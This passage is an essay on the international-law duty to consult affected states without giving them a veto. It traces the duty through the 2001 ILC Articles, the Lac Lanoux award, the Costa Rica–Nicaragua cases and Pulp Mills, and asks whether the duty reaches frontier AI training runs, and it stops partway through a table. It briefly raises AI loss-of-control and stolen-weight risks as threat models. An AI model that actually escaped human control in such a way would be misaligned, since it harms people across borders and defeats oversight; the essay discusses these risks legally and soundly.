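# Consultation Without a Veto in International Law and Its Application to AI Training Runs

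## The duty to consult and why it might reach a training run

International law can oblige a state that plans a risky project to consult the states that the project may harm. The planning state must tell them about the danger and weigh their objections before it decides, but it does not normally need their permission. Arbitrators and judges developed this rule in disputes over shared waters, beginning with the Lac Lanoux award of 1957, which allowed France to go ahead with a hydroelectric scheme that Spain opposed. Governments have since argued over similar duties concerning factories, land reclamation and the release of water from a nuclear plant.

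Suppose that a laboratory in one country plans to train an AI model more capable than any before it, and that governments elsewhere think the training or the resulting model could endanger their people. Those governments might ask for information, a say in the precautions, a delay, or the right to stop the project. These demands have different legal standing, and the law on all of them developed around projects very unlike a computation in a data centre.

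### From assessment to decision

The duty to consult rests on a broader duty to prevent significant transboundary harm. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015*, which decided two linked disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, restates that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to the environment of another state. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. The state is responsible for taking enough care, and must take more when the hazard is greater, but it does not guarantee that no accident will happen.

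Consultation is part of that care. In legal terms, the state of origin is the country that hosts the project, and an affected state is a country that the project may harm. In the usual sequence, the state of origin first assesses the risk. If it finds a significant risk, it notifies the affected state and sends the technical information behind its finding. The affected state studies the information and replies. If either state asks for consultations, the two must hold them. The talks may become a negotiation over the terms of an agreement. The state of origin then decides whether to authorise the project and on what conditions.

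Consultation is easily confused with notification, which requires less, and prior consent, which requires more. A government that sends its neighbour a finished plan and a starting date has only notified it. Consultation requires the state of origin to hear the reply while the plan can still change. A requirement of prior consent would effectively give the affected state a veto, because the project could not proceed until that state agreed. A government that redesigns a spillway after its neighbour's engineers object has consulted, even if the neighbour still opposes the dam.

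### The 2001 Articles on Prevention

The standard text on the duty to consult is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), whose nineteen articles set out the steps in order. The United Nations General Assembly created the Commission, a body of legal experts, to codify and develop international law.

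Article 1 limits the Articles to activities that international law does not prohibit but that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". Because the Articles cover activities that are not prohibited, an affected state can insist on precautions without having to prove that the project is illegal, but for the same reason it has no veto. Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission's last rapporteur on the subject, traces this scope in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* to a wish to regulate dangerous activities "without recourse to prohibition". The official commentary gives affected states a right to take part in designing how the risk is managed, and in the same paragraph denies them a right to block the activity.

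Article 2 defines risk by the combined effect of how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, so it covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. "Significant" means more than detectable, though the harm need not be serious or substantial. A very low probability of merely significant harm is not covered. The Commission offers no formula or numbers. One government may put the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, and they cannot tell from the definition whether the second figure is still high enough. This gap matters for AI because the gravest harms that people fear from it are improbable and disastrous, or at least have probabilities nobody can agree on. The definition is otherwise broad. It includes harm to people, property and the environment, and the two states need not share a border.

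Article 7 requires the state of origin to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. According to the commentary, the operator, often a private company, will usually carry out the assessment, while a body designated by the state evaluates it and the state accepts responsibility for the conclusions. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the state of origin to notify the affected state and send it the assessment and the available technical information, including the analysis as well as the raw data. The state of origin must then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding on authorisation. Six months is a modest delay for a dam, but it could be longer than an entire training run.

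The notification duty covers private projects as well as public ones, so it would not matter whether a company or a ministry owned the laboratory. But the procedure depends on the state having an official decision it can delay. Article 6 therefore obliges the state of origin to require prior authorisation for any activity within the Articles' scope. A country that let its laboratories train models without permission would have to create a permit requirement before it could delay a permit.

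Article 9 requires the states concerned to consult if any of them requests it. They must agree at the start on a reasonable timetable and look for preventive measures acceptable to both sides, based on an "equitable balance of interests". Article 10 lists factors to weigh, including the degree of risk, the activity's value to the state of origin, the cost of prevention, whether the activity could be carried out elsewhere or by other means, and the standards the affected state applies to comparable activities of its own. An affected state that let its own laboratories train similar models without safeguards would therefore negotiate from a weak position. If the talks fail, Article 9(3) allows the state of origin to proceed so long as it still takes the other side's interests into account. Article 14 lets it withhold vital security information and industrial secrets.

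### What binds states and what does not

The Articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju recalls that the General Assembly only took note of them, and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a web page last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. No state can therefore sue another for breaching Article 8 as such. However, customary law binds every state. It consists of rules that arise when states generally follow a practice as a matter of legal obligation.

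The core of the sequence does have that status. In the 2015 judgment, the International Court of Justice stated that where an assessment confirms a risk of significant transboundary harm, the planning state must notify the affected state and consult it in good faith, if that is necessary to work out how to prevent or reduce the risk. Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the opposing parties, both accepted that such a duty exists in general international law. In *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, the legal scholar Foster reads the Court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change as confirming two customary duties that bind all states whatever treaties they have joined, one to prevent significant environmental harm and one to cooperate in protecting the environment. The opinion lists notification and consultation among the elements of due diligence, and Foster adds that earlier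 practice had also treated them as a separate requirement.

The details have weaker legal support. The Court's 2015 formula does not include the six-month limit, the agreed timetable, or the fact-finding commission that either side may demand under Article 19 if they cannot settle a dispute. A state of origin could depart from any of these and still argue that it had consulted in good faith.

### Who decides that there is a risk

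The dispute over Nicaragua's dredging shows how much depends on the first step. In 2006 Nicaragua planned to dredge the Lower San Juan, a river along its border with Costa Rica, to make it easier to navigate. Costa Rica feared that the work would draw water away from the Colorado River, a branch in its own territory, and damage a protected wetland there. It complained that Nicaragua had neither assessed these effects properly nor consulted it about them.

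The International Court of Justice has put these duties in order. Before starting an activity, a state must find out whether the activity carries a risk of significant harm abroad. If it does, the state must carry out an environmental impact assessment, though it may largely decide what the assessment covers. The duties to notify and consult arise only if the assessment confirms the risk.

The judges found from the evidence that the dredging had never carried such a risk. A 2006 Nicaraguan study had concluded that the programme would not significantly affect the Colorado's flow, and experts for both sides later agreed. The Colorado takes about 90 per cent of the San Juan's water where the two divide. Nicaragua put the loss from dredging at less than 2 per cent of what reaches the Colorado, and Costa Rica offered no higher figure. Because there was no significant risk, Nicaragua did not have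 to carry out a full assessment, so it did not have to notify or consult anyone.

The logic is tidy, but it leaves the first judgement to the government that wants the project, or to the company it is relying on. An optimistic initial look can end the matter before any other state hears of it. The result was odder in the companion case, about a road that Costa Rica had built along the same river. The Court held that Costa Rica had broken its duty to carry out an impact assessment, then declined to examine whether it should have notified and consulted Nicaragua, because Costa Rica had made no assessment. In *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, Dugard, whom Costa Rica had appointed to the bench for the case, dissented on the dredging. He thought that Nicaragua should have assessed the project and consulted Costa Rica, and that the majority had not applied to the dredging the reasoning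 it applied to the road.

But the state of origin's view is not final. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, risk is judged objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a government cannot avoid its duties by underestimating the danger or failing to look for it. Under Article 11, a state that has received no notification but has reasonable grounds for concern may send the state of origin a documented request for one. The state of origin must then either notify it or explain in writing why it need not. If the explanation does not satisfy the other state, the two must consult. During consultations, the state of origin must, if asked, introduce feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. Judges can also examine the evidence afresh, as they did here.

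None of this would work quickly or easily for AI. The ruling on the dredging came nine years after Nicaragua's study, and a court can rule only if it has jurisdiction over both states. Hydrologists on opposing sides could agree on the flow of a river, but well-informed observers of AI disagree about how likely disaster is and how to measure that likelihood, so appealing to a properly informed observer gives little guidance.

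It is also somewhat uncertain what a foreign state could complain of before anything had gone wrong. Early drafts of the Commission's scheme provided that failure to follow the procedure would not by itself give rise to a right of action. Pemmaraju reports that a later rapporteur proposed deleting this provision after criticism from inside and outside the Commission. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, observes that no court has yet found a breach of the forward-looking side of the prevention duty without material harm, though she thinks such a breach is possible. The ruling on Costa Rica's road comes close, because the Court found a breach of the duty to assess without proof that the road had caused significant harm. But the link between the procedural steps and the duty of prevention remains unclear, and *Procedure and Substance in International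 Environmental Law*, a comment from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), describes the Court's statements on it as ambiguous.

### What a training run is

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. Training a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, typically takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with arbitrary values. The system predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with the real one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across trillions of words. In later stages, developers reward the model for doing tasks well, such as writing code or operating software. They measure the size of a run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations,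 and the largest runs use more than 10²⁵. The result is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Developers can forecast roughly how capable the model will be, but not exactly what it will be able to do.

Most of the cross-border harm that people expect from such a model would come after training. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Partnership on AI essay published by Just Security, covers agents, which pursue goals through software tools without constant supervision. It warns of sophisticated malware, disinformation, errors that spread through connected systems, and a loss of human control, and it predicts that the danger will grow if agents enter sectors such as energy and finance. The most extreme possible harm is human extinction. A foreign government might still reasonably care about the training run itself, because it produces weights that thieves can steal. A model that operates software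 during training could also, in principle, do damage before anyone decides to release it.

### Whether the duty covers AI

The most direct legal argument for extending the duty comes from Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*. They argue that international obligations generally apply regardless of the technology involved, and that two customary rules already oblige states to be careful with AI. The first, from the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment on mines in Albanian waters, is that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The second is the no-harm principle, on which the Commission built its Articles. It covers lawful activities too, and it requires diligence even when significant harm is only a risk. Because states must also keep up with scientific developments, Coco and Dias conclude that even a slight chance of malfunction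 demands the utmost care where the application is dangerous, as with AI that controls a nuclear facility's power systems.

The main objection starts from the words "physical consequences" in Article 1. The International Law Commission chose them to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm from monetary or socio-economic policy. Under its commentary, the activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must flow from that quality. For example, a stockpile of weapons falls within the Articles because it might explode by accident, not because someone might fire the weapons in a war. The customary rule also leans toward physical harm. It developed through cases about rivers and pollution, and when the Court states it, as in 2015, it refers to environmental harm.

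Coco and Dias reply that the rule is older than environmental law, with roots in disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. They quote an early rapporteur, who wrote in 1983 that there had never been any intention to confine the topic to ecological questions. They read the physical limit in the Articles as a practical choice about what to codify, and point out that state practice has recognised other kinds of harm, including lost revenue, the cost of relocating people and anxiety about possible nuclear damage. The history is the stronger part of this reply, because the examples of non-physical harm are few and at least one, the anxiety, still concerns a physical accident.

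The stockpile comparison supports different conclusions for different risks. If the fear is that criminals or a hostile government will misuse a finished model, the harm depends on someone else's later choice, as it does when stored weapons are fired. If the fear is that developers will lose control of the model and that it will disable a power grid, the case looks more like the accidental explosion, though the danger would come from what the model can do and not from any property of the chips. The drafting history gives a little support to a broader reading. A draft commentary that the International Law Commission (2001) circulated in June of that year required the consequence to arise "in response to a natural law" and not "from an intervening policy decision". The final version left out both phrases but kept the stockpile example, so the omission is weak evidence.

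The International Court of Justice has also widened the rule in a way that may prove useful. Its 2010 Pulp Mills judgment referred to impact assessments for industrial activities, but in 2015 the Court explained that the principle applies generally to any proposed activity that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. Sulyok relies on customary prevention in this way for solar geoengineering (proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight), which, like AI, has no treaty of its own. Applying the rule to AI would stretch it further, because a cyberattack, unlike a change in the monsoon, is not plainly environmental harm.

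In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) derive a positive duty to regulate AI from the precautionary principle and the human right to life, without relying on physical consequences. Under the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay in preventing serious or irreversible damage. The right to life obliges states to protect people against threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Together, they argue, these require states to regulate AI so as to reduce the risk of human extinction. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely extinction is, but consider the size of the possible loss reason enough to act. They also acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the contours of the precautionary principle, so much of their argument depends on a contested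 premise. Because the duty is only to regulate, a government could in theory meet it without consulting its neighbours.

The examples in Coco and Dias's 2021 chapter similarly concern the use and testing of AI systems, such as robots or disinformation tools. The safeguards they list at the beginning include impact assessments and human oversight but not consultation with foreign states. They also hold that a state breaches the no-harm principle only after harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate for it, which would be of little help if the harm were a catastrophe. These works therefore do not derive a right of consultation over a particular training run from the general duty of care. Just Security is cautious even about the general duty, saying that international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they allow the development of AI agents on their territory,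 and that state responsibility usually attaches to harm that someone could have foreseen.

A government that asked to be consulted about a foreign training run would have a respectable legal argument that the duty applied, strongest where it feared an accident with physical effects, but the state of origin would have a respectable answer. This leaves the question of what the state of origin would have to do if the duty did apply, and what other states would gain from it. Much of the answer goes back to the 1957 Lake Lanoux arbitration between France and Spain.

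## The Lac Lanoux award of 1957

Lake Lanoux (Lac Lanoux in French) lies high in the French Pyrenees near the borders with Spain and Andorra. Every stream that feeds it rises in France. Its water leaves through the Font-Vive, a headwater of the river Carol, which runs for about 25 kilometres through France, crosses into Spain at Puigcerdà and joins rivers that flow to the Mediterranean. The lake supplied roughly a quarter of the Carol's water. The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) is the main record of the dispute over that water. According to a note added to one excerpt of the award, 18,000 farmers used the Carol in Spain.

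Électricité de France, the state power company, wanted to dam Lac Lanoux and raise its storage from 17 to 70 million cubic metres. Sandonato de León (2008), in *L'affaire relatif à l'utilisation des eaux du lac Lanoux*, attributes the engineers' interest in the site to the steep drop below the lake. The company would send the water down through turbines to the Ariège, a river on the Atlantic side of the mountains. A tunnel would then carry an equal quantity from the Ariège back to the Carol, still inside France and upstream of the canal that supplied Puigcerdà. If the tunnel failed, valves could release water from the lake. Spain would receive as much water as before, but the water would normally come from the Ariège, and its delivery would depend on operators in France.

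France and Spain had fixed this stretch of their border in the Treaty of Bayonne of 26 May 1866, and an Additional Act of the same date regulated the waters they shared. Article 8 placed water under the sovereignty of the state where it lay, subject to any changes the two governments agreed. Articles 9 and 10 protected existing users and divided what remained at low water. Article 11 required a state planning works that might change the course or volume of a shared river to notify the authorities across the border in advance, so that people there could lodge claims, and to safeguard interests on both sides. None of these articles expressly requires the other government's agreement to new works. Spain argued that the Act as a whole implied such a requirement, and that general international law and the old customs of the Pyrenees supported it.

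### Forty years of bargaining

According to Sandonato de León, French officials dropped a plan for an irrigation canal using these waters in 1858, after protests from Spain and from French users. A hydroelectric plan in 1917 would have sent the lake's water to the Atlantic, and Spain asked France not to proceed without notice and agreement. France promised notice in January 1918. In February 1920 its foreign ministry went further and told the Spanish ambassador that it too thought the question could be settled definitively only with Spain's agreement. The governments then argued for years about the powers of a joint commission, until war stopped the talks.

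Talks resumed in February 1949. A commission of engineers would study the lake, and the existing state of affairs would not change until the governments decided otherwise "by common accord". The engineers met that August but achieved nothing. In 1950 Électricité de France applied for a concession and proposed to return all the diverted water, but the French government believed it was obliged to return only what Spanish users actually needed. In May 1953 the local prefect told the governor of Gerona that France would go ahead on those terms, and invited Spain to say what compensation it wanted. Spain asked France to halt until the engineers had met. France replied that it had not started work and was not about to. In January 1954 it adopted the company's proposal to return all the water.

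France kept improving its offers. In December 1955, at a new joint commission in Madrid, it guaranteed that the Carol would receive at least 20 million cubic metres a year, even if the lake had collected less. It also offered a Franco-Spanish body to supervise the works and the return of the water, and access to the installations for a member of the Spanish consulate in Toulouse. In March 1956, in Paris, it offered to time the return to suit Spanish farmers, with all the water returned in the irrigation season and less in winter, so that the amounts taken and returned would be equal over the year. A reserve carried over from year to year would let Spain draw extra water in an exceptionally dry year.

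On 5 March 1956 the head of the Spanish delegation refused, replying that any plan to take the lake's water out of its natural course was unacceptable and that it was therefore useless to discuss quantities. Spain had proposed its own design, which would keep the water in the Carol basin and, by Spanish calculations, generate only ten per cent less energy, but France would not accept the loss. On 6 March the commission gave up. France announced that it was resuming its freedom of action, and construction restarted on 3 April.

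Spain's objections do not explain all of France's concessions, because Électricité de France had already proposed full return in 1950. The French government adopted that proposal a few months after Spain protested in June 1953, but the arbitrators did not explain why it changed its mind. The later concessions match Spain's concerns more closely. Inspection and joint supervision addressed the fear of depending on French goodwill, and the seasonal schedule addressed the shortage of water for irrigation. The minimum guarantee would give Spain more water in a dry year than the natural flow, because France would make up the difference from a river that had never flowed to Spain. Spain could therefore get this guarantee only from a plan that included the diversion it opposed.

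### The risks Spain alleged

A 1929 treaty between France and Spain provided for arbitration, and in November 1956 they agreed to use it. The Swedish ambassador Sture Petrén chaired the five-member tribunal, which included a law professor from Madrid and another from Paris. The tribunal began work in January 1957 and gave its award on 16 November. By then France had largely finished the works but had not yet diverted any water.

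The governments had asked only whether building without prior agreement would breach the 1866 treaty and its Additional Act. The arbitrators kept to that question, but they used general international law to interpret the texts. They therefore discussed custom as part of interpreting a treaty, although lawyers have applied their remarks much more widely. Sandonato de León, for instance, reads the award as containing early versions of rules that later appeared in conventions on international watercourses.

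The arbitrators first considered whether the plan would infringe Spain's rights. Spain argued that a state may not exchange water between two river basins without consent, even litre for litre. The arbitrators disagreed, reasoning that water is interchangeable and that the law treats a basin as a unit only "to the extent that it corresponds to human realities". The farmers would have as much water as before. Spain might have had a case if the returned water carried pollution or arrived at a harmful temperature, but it alleged neither.

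Spain had also not shown that the machinery was unusually dangerous. It had mentioned complicated controls, negligence at the gates and a blocked tunnel, but works of the same type all over the world carried such hazards. The Arbitral Tribunal observed that nobody had clearly asserted that the project carried "an abnormal risk", either for relations between the neighbours or for the use of the water. Any accidental interruption in the return of the water would be occasional, and both governments accepted that it would not breach Article 9. The arbitrators did not define an abnormal risk or say what would follow if a state proved one. The phrase leaves room to argue for a stricter rule for exceptional dangers, but the award does not establish one.

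Spain's deeper complaint was political. Once France could shut off the water, Spain would be at its mercy, although the treaty had made the two countries equals. The arbitrators replied that the treaty made them equal in law, not in fact, since equality in fact would have required it to forbid military works on both sides of the frontier. They wrote that "the growing ascendancy of man over the forces and the secrets of nature" had given people instruments that they could use to break their promises as well as for the common good. But "the risk of an evil use" had so far not produced a rule that a state could possess such instruments only with "the authorization of the States which may possibly be threatened". They found nothing in the treaty or in general international law to stop a state, acting for legitimate reasons, from gaining the power to injure a neighbour seriously by breaking its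 word.

That passage is very broad, but the reasons given around it are specific to the case. France had given a formal assurance, and the law does not presume bad faith. No one claimed that either state had ever knowingly broken the rules on shared water. If France had diverted the water, it could have dried up only part of the Carol, would have cut off French fields along with Spanish ones, and would have exposed itself to what the arbitrators called "formidable reprisals" along the whole frontier. The words "so far" also limit the passage to state practice as of 1957, which states were free to change.

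### The argument against a veto

After finding that the plan left Spain's rights intact, the arbitrators asked whether France needed Spain's agreement anyway. A rule that lets a state use its powers only by agreement with another state is an "essential restriction" on sovereignty, and they would accept one only on "clear and convincing evidence". Such arrangements do exist, for example where two states govern a territory jointly, but they are rare. The arbitrators applied this heavier burden of proof only to the claim to a veto, and refused to read every limit on sovereignty narrowly. They described sovereignty as a presumption that "must bend before all international obligations".

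The presumption favours whoever controls the project. Spain contended that the two countries shared the use of the river, that neither had absolute sovereignty over it, and that one-sided French control would upset the balance between them. On that view, France, not Spain, needed clear evidence of a right to alter a shared river alone. Part of the answer was that Article 8 put the lake under French sovereignty, and the other part was that the Carol would reach Spain unchanged. If the works had damaged Spanish territory, both governments could have invoked their sovereignty, and the presumption would have settled much less.

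The arbitrators next considered what happens under a consent rule when talks fail. The state of origin loses its power to act because of what may be the "unconditional and arbitrary opposition of another State". The rule therefore gives the other state a veto over what the state of origin does on its own territory. Spain's refusal in March 1956 even to discuss quantities made this danger easy to imagine.

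A consent requirement need not cause paralysis, though. A treaty could forbid unreasonable refusals and let a tribunal judge them. States can also attach conditions to their consent. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Summary of Decisions by International Tribunals Including Arbitral Awards*, the United States consented in 1903 to a Canadian dam joining an American island to a Canadian one, on condition that Canada alter the dam if it injured American interests and compensate property owners for any damage. The arbitrators answered that Spain's theory, pushed to the extreme, meant either general paralysis or sending every dispute to a third party, and that practice supported neither. This is true of states in general, but it has less force between two states that already had an arbitration treaty. A consent rule does give the objector most of the bargaining power if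 nobody can review a refusal. Complete freedom to build would give the builder just as great an advantage, so the rejection of a veto depends a good deal on the duties of good faith that the arbitrators put in its place.

The arbitrators then turned to state practice. Spain had filed a collection of treaties in which countries sharing a river promised not to alter it without consent, along with decisions by German, Swiss and American federal courts and the views of more than thirty jurists. But the arbitrators thought that states usually accept a duty to seek an agreement without making their power to act depend on reaching one. They relied mainly on the Geneva Convention of 1923 on hydraulic power affecting more than one state. The convention's negotiators had rejected a first draft that made agreements compulsory. The final text left each state free, "within the framework of international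 law", to carry out the hydraulic works it wanted on its own territory, and required it only to join in a common study. The arbitrators concluded that a requirement of prior agreement could not be "established as a custom, even less as a general principle of law".

The drafting history is good evidence that governments did not want a general duty of consent in 1923. The final text is weaker evidence, because the words "within the framework of international law" preserve whatever limits that law already contained. Spain's treaties are ambiguous too, since states that promise each other a veto may be confirming a rule or making an exception to one. But Smith's 1931 survey of river treaties supports the arbitrators. He concluded that the treaties did not support "an absolute right of veto", although they did protect each state from material injury when a neighbour acted alone. McCaffrey, the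 International Law Commission's rapporteur on the subject, quoted the survey in *The law of the non-navigational uses of international watercourses* in 1986.

Governments' statements in these disputes are less reliable, because they tend to depend on whether the government is upstream or downstream. McCaffrey recalls that in 1895 the American Attorney General, Judson Harmon, claimed absolute sovereignty over the upper Rio Grande against Mexico. When Canada later planned to divert the Columbia, the United States was downstream and argued much as Mexico had. France and Spain were also inconsistent. Spain reminded the arbitrators that France had once insisted on prior agreement in the Val d'Aran, where the water flows from Spain into France. France replied that Spain had authorised works there without even consulting it.

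The French note of 1920 also looked like an admission that Spain's consent was necessary. The arbitrators drew no direct conclusion from it, because under the plans of that time France would have kept much of the diverted water. They added that governments in long negotiations often use loose language without giving up their legal position, and France had restated its own in 1922.

If the loss of water matters in reading the note, it also matters in reading the award. France's pleading denied that a state must obtain its neighbour's consent, but only where the neighbour's interests "do not suffer serious prejudice". The arbitrators did not need to decide whether a principle forbids an upstream state from altering a river in a way that seriously harms its neighbour, because this river would reach Spain unchanged. Such a principle would be a prohibition rather than a veto, though in practice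 the neighbour could waive it in return for payment. The award rejects a general rule requiring consent, but it does so in a case where the arbitrators had already found that the project did not harm Spain's rights.

Spain also argued from the text that the duty to give notice in Article 11 implied a duty to obtain agreement, since the purpose of notice was to protect the other side. The arbitrators thought this illogical. If the drafters had wanted to require agreement, they would have said so, and they would not have needed to mention notice, because nobody can agree to a plan without hearing of it. Notice could serve the more limited purpose of letting Spain protect its users' claims to compensation and, so far as possible, its general interests.

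Finally, each state judges the facts and the law for itself, reasonably and in good faith. If its neighbour judges them differently, the two normally negotiate or go to a third party. In the meantime, a state need not suspend its activities merely because there is a dispute, unless it has promised to. If it goes ahead and turns out to have exceeded its rights, it is responsible for the breach.

This arrangement is fair to the affected state when a tribunal is available and the builder can undo the harm or pay for it. Spain had both protections. The 1929 treaty gave it a tribunal, and the award came before France had diverted any water, so a ruling for Spain would have arrived in time. Without these protections, holding the builder responsible afterward is a much weaker safeguard, and whether the reasoning holds for catastrophic harm is a separate question.

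### Suspending the works

Spain also relied on the 1949 promise to leave things as they were. The Arbitral Tribunal said that for negotiations to go well, governments must consent to suspend the full exercise of their rights while they talk, and that it is normal for them to give undertakings to do so. But it said that a state that bound itself unconditionally until the two sides agreed would lose "the very right to negotiate", and that nobody should presume a state had meant to do this.

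The arbitrators therefore treated the 1949 pledge as temporary, lasting only while the commission of engineers showed some real activity. The commission had gone dormant after its first meeting, and when it met again at Perpignan in August 1955 it recorded that it could accomplish nothing, so the pledge had certainly ended by then. France gave two further undertakings that autumn, both for a limited time, and resumed building after they had run out. On this reasoning, a state has to pause only if it has promised to, and the affected state has to bargain for that promise. In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice later treated the pause as a legal duty.

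### What good faith required

The arbitrators insisted that the duty to negotiate was real even though it gave no veto. They said sanctions could follow if a state broke off discussions without justification, delayed abnormally, disregarded agreed procedures, systematically refused to consider the other side's proposals or interests, or otherwise violated good faith. They did not say what the sanctions would be. These violations concern how a government behaves rather than whether its final decision is wise, which makes them easier to judge from letters and minutes.

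The arbitrators were equally firm about notification. In 1954 France had argued that Article 11 no longer applied, because it would return all the water and Spain could suffer no harm. The arbitrators did not accept that a state planning works could decide this alone. They held that the state that may be affected "is the sole judge of its interests" and may insist on notice if it receives none. This is more generous to the affected state than the International Court of Justice's 2015 sequence, which starts from the state of origin's own assessment. But it lets Spain decide only what its interests are, not how much weight they will receive. France had in fact given notice, and nobody disputed that it had.

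The arbitrators read "interests" widely, to include any interest the works might affect, even if no legal right protected it. But they distinguished interests from rights. Spanish users had a right to the water the 1866 Act guaranteed them. Spain had an interest in a reservoir that served its farms, but no right to one, because it could not have made France build one if France had chosen to build nothing. "France is entitled to exercise her rights; she cannot ignore Spanish interests," the arbitrators wrote. Spain could demand that France respect its rights but only consider its interests.

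Consideration required the state of origin to seek to satisfy the other side's interests as far as its own allowed, and to show a genuine concern to reconcile the two. Taking note of complaints was not enough. The state could draw up its plan without involving the neighbour. It had to examine any plan the neighbour submitted, but could still prefer its own. In Madrid the French delegation had compared three schemes. Spain had been ready to accept either of the two that France liked less, and complained that France had imposed the one it preferred. The arbitrators replied that France was exercising a right, since the works were on its territory and it bore the cost and the responsibility.

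A state of origin must also give the other side's interests a reasonable place in the plan it finally adopts, even if negotiations have collapsed because the other side was intransigent. France therefore still had to consider the interests of Spanish farmers after Spain's refusal of March 1956. To judge whether the plan was reasonable, the arbitrators looked at how the negotiations had developed, which interests each side had raised and what each had been ready to concede to protect them. They found that the French position had become "very flexible and even transformed". France had first offered compensation without any return of water, then partial return, then full return and finally the guarantees. The arbitrators held that the plan met the requirements of Article 11 and that France could carry it out without Spain's agreement.

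This leaves the state of origin wide discretion. The arbitrators did not say how to measure a reasonable place, and they admitted that deciding whether a state had done enough was a delicate matter. A tribunal that judges good faith by how much a government has conceded also rewards a harsh opening position. There is little sign that France used this tactic, since its final offers went beyond the full return that Électricité de France had proposed in 1950. But another government could present a retreat to the plan it always wanted as a series of concessions, and the award contains no test for detecting this.

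### The agreement of 1958

Eight months after the award, on 12 July 1958, the two governments signed a settlement in Madrid. Its text appears with a later amendment as the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* (1970). The power company had to return as much water as it diverted from the natural flow, and at least 20 million cubic metres a year. Each government would appoint three members to a supervisory commission. A Spanish official in Toulouse, who could come from the authority that managed the Ebro basin, would have free access to the installations at all times. France had to end any breach and, where necessary, compensate for the damage. Disputes would go to arbitration under the 1929 treaty.

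Much of this had been on offer since December 1955. But the governments had disagreed since 1917 about whether Spain could refuse, and Spain had declined to discuss terms while that question was open. Once the arbitrators answered it, the governments agreed on terms in less than a year. This is evidence against the view that courts and arbitrators have no role in disputes over rivers, with which *The Rôle of Adjudication in International River Disputes* (Laylin and Bianchi) opens its study of the case.

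An annex to the agreement dealt with measurement, on which Spain's supply now depended. Engineers would calculate the natural inflow to the lake as A = Vr − P + T, where Vr was the change in the volume stored, P the water pumped up from tributaries of the Ariège, and T the water that had gone down through the turbines. The company had to install its measuring devices in pairs, to improve accuracy and in case one failed. It would normally return each week's total inflow at a steady rate during the following week.

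That weekly schedule did not account for the farming year. In 1965 the joint commission proposed a schedule much like the one Spain had refused in March 1956, and the governments adopted it in January 1970. France would start returning the diverted water each May and continue until it had returned the full amount. The company could not slow the flow in July or August, and the volumes diverted and returned would balance over a year. Neither text includes the reserve for dry years that France had offered at the March 1956 meeting.

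## The Pulp Mills judgment of 2010

The Lac Lanoux arbitrators thought that a state had to pause a disputed project only if it had promised to. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice went further, holding that Uruguay had no right to authorise or start building two pulp mills while it was still negotiating with Argentina. The court also held that once the talks had failed, Uruguay could build without Argentina's agreement and without waiting for a court to rule.

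### The mills and the river treaty

The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 2002 a company created by the Spanish firm ENCE applied to build a mill on the Uruguayan bank near Fray Bentos, opposite the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú. In late 2003 a Finnish firm, Botnia, proposed a larger mill a few kilometres downstream. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) puts the combined investment at $1.7 billion, the largest in Uruguay's history. People on both banks worried that dioxins and other pollutants would harm fish, honeybees and fruit crops. But the jobs and export income would go to Uruguay, while people on the Argentine side expected no economic benefit and feared for their farms and tourist trade.

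The two governments already had a procedure for such projects under a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, which set up a joint river commission known by its Spanish initials, CARU. Under Articles 7 to 12, a government planning works that could affect the river must first inform CARU. CARU then has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country. If CARU thinks it might, or cannot decide, the government must notify the other country through CARU and supply the technical data.

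The neighbour then has 180 days to reply. The works may go ahead unless it objects, in which case it must identify the parts of the plan that could do harm, give technical reasons and suggest changes. The governments then have another 180 days to reach an agreement, after which either may take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. The full sequence lasts about thirteen months, and CARU can extend the time for a reply if the plan is complicated.

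CARU's opening review lasts only 30 days, but it gives the neighbour more power than that suggests. Greenwood (2010) points out in *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* that each country's delegation has one vote and the treaty has no way to break a tie. CARU therefore cannot clear a project if the neighbour's delegation objects, so Argentina could always insist on full notification, provided that Uruguay told CARU about the project. Under the general rules that the Court set out in 2015, by contrast, the state of origin makes the first judgement about risk and can end the process at that point.

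### What Uruguay approved and what it disclosed

Uruguay licensed the mills in stages. It accepted the project in principle with an initial environmental authorisation, and later issued permits for site clearance, foundations and construction. The judgment and Greenwood's opinion give the dates.

| Date | Uruguay's approvals | What CARU and Argentina received |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2003 | | After two requests, Uruguay sends CARU a public summary of the ENCE impact assessment |
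| 9 October 2003 | Initial authorisation of the ENCE mill | CARU is still waiting for details it requested in August and September |
| 27 October to 7 November 2003 | | Uruguay sends Argentina the ENCE assessment, then the environment ministry's whole file |
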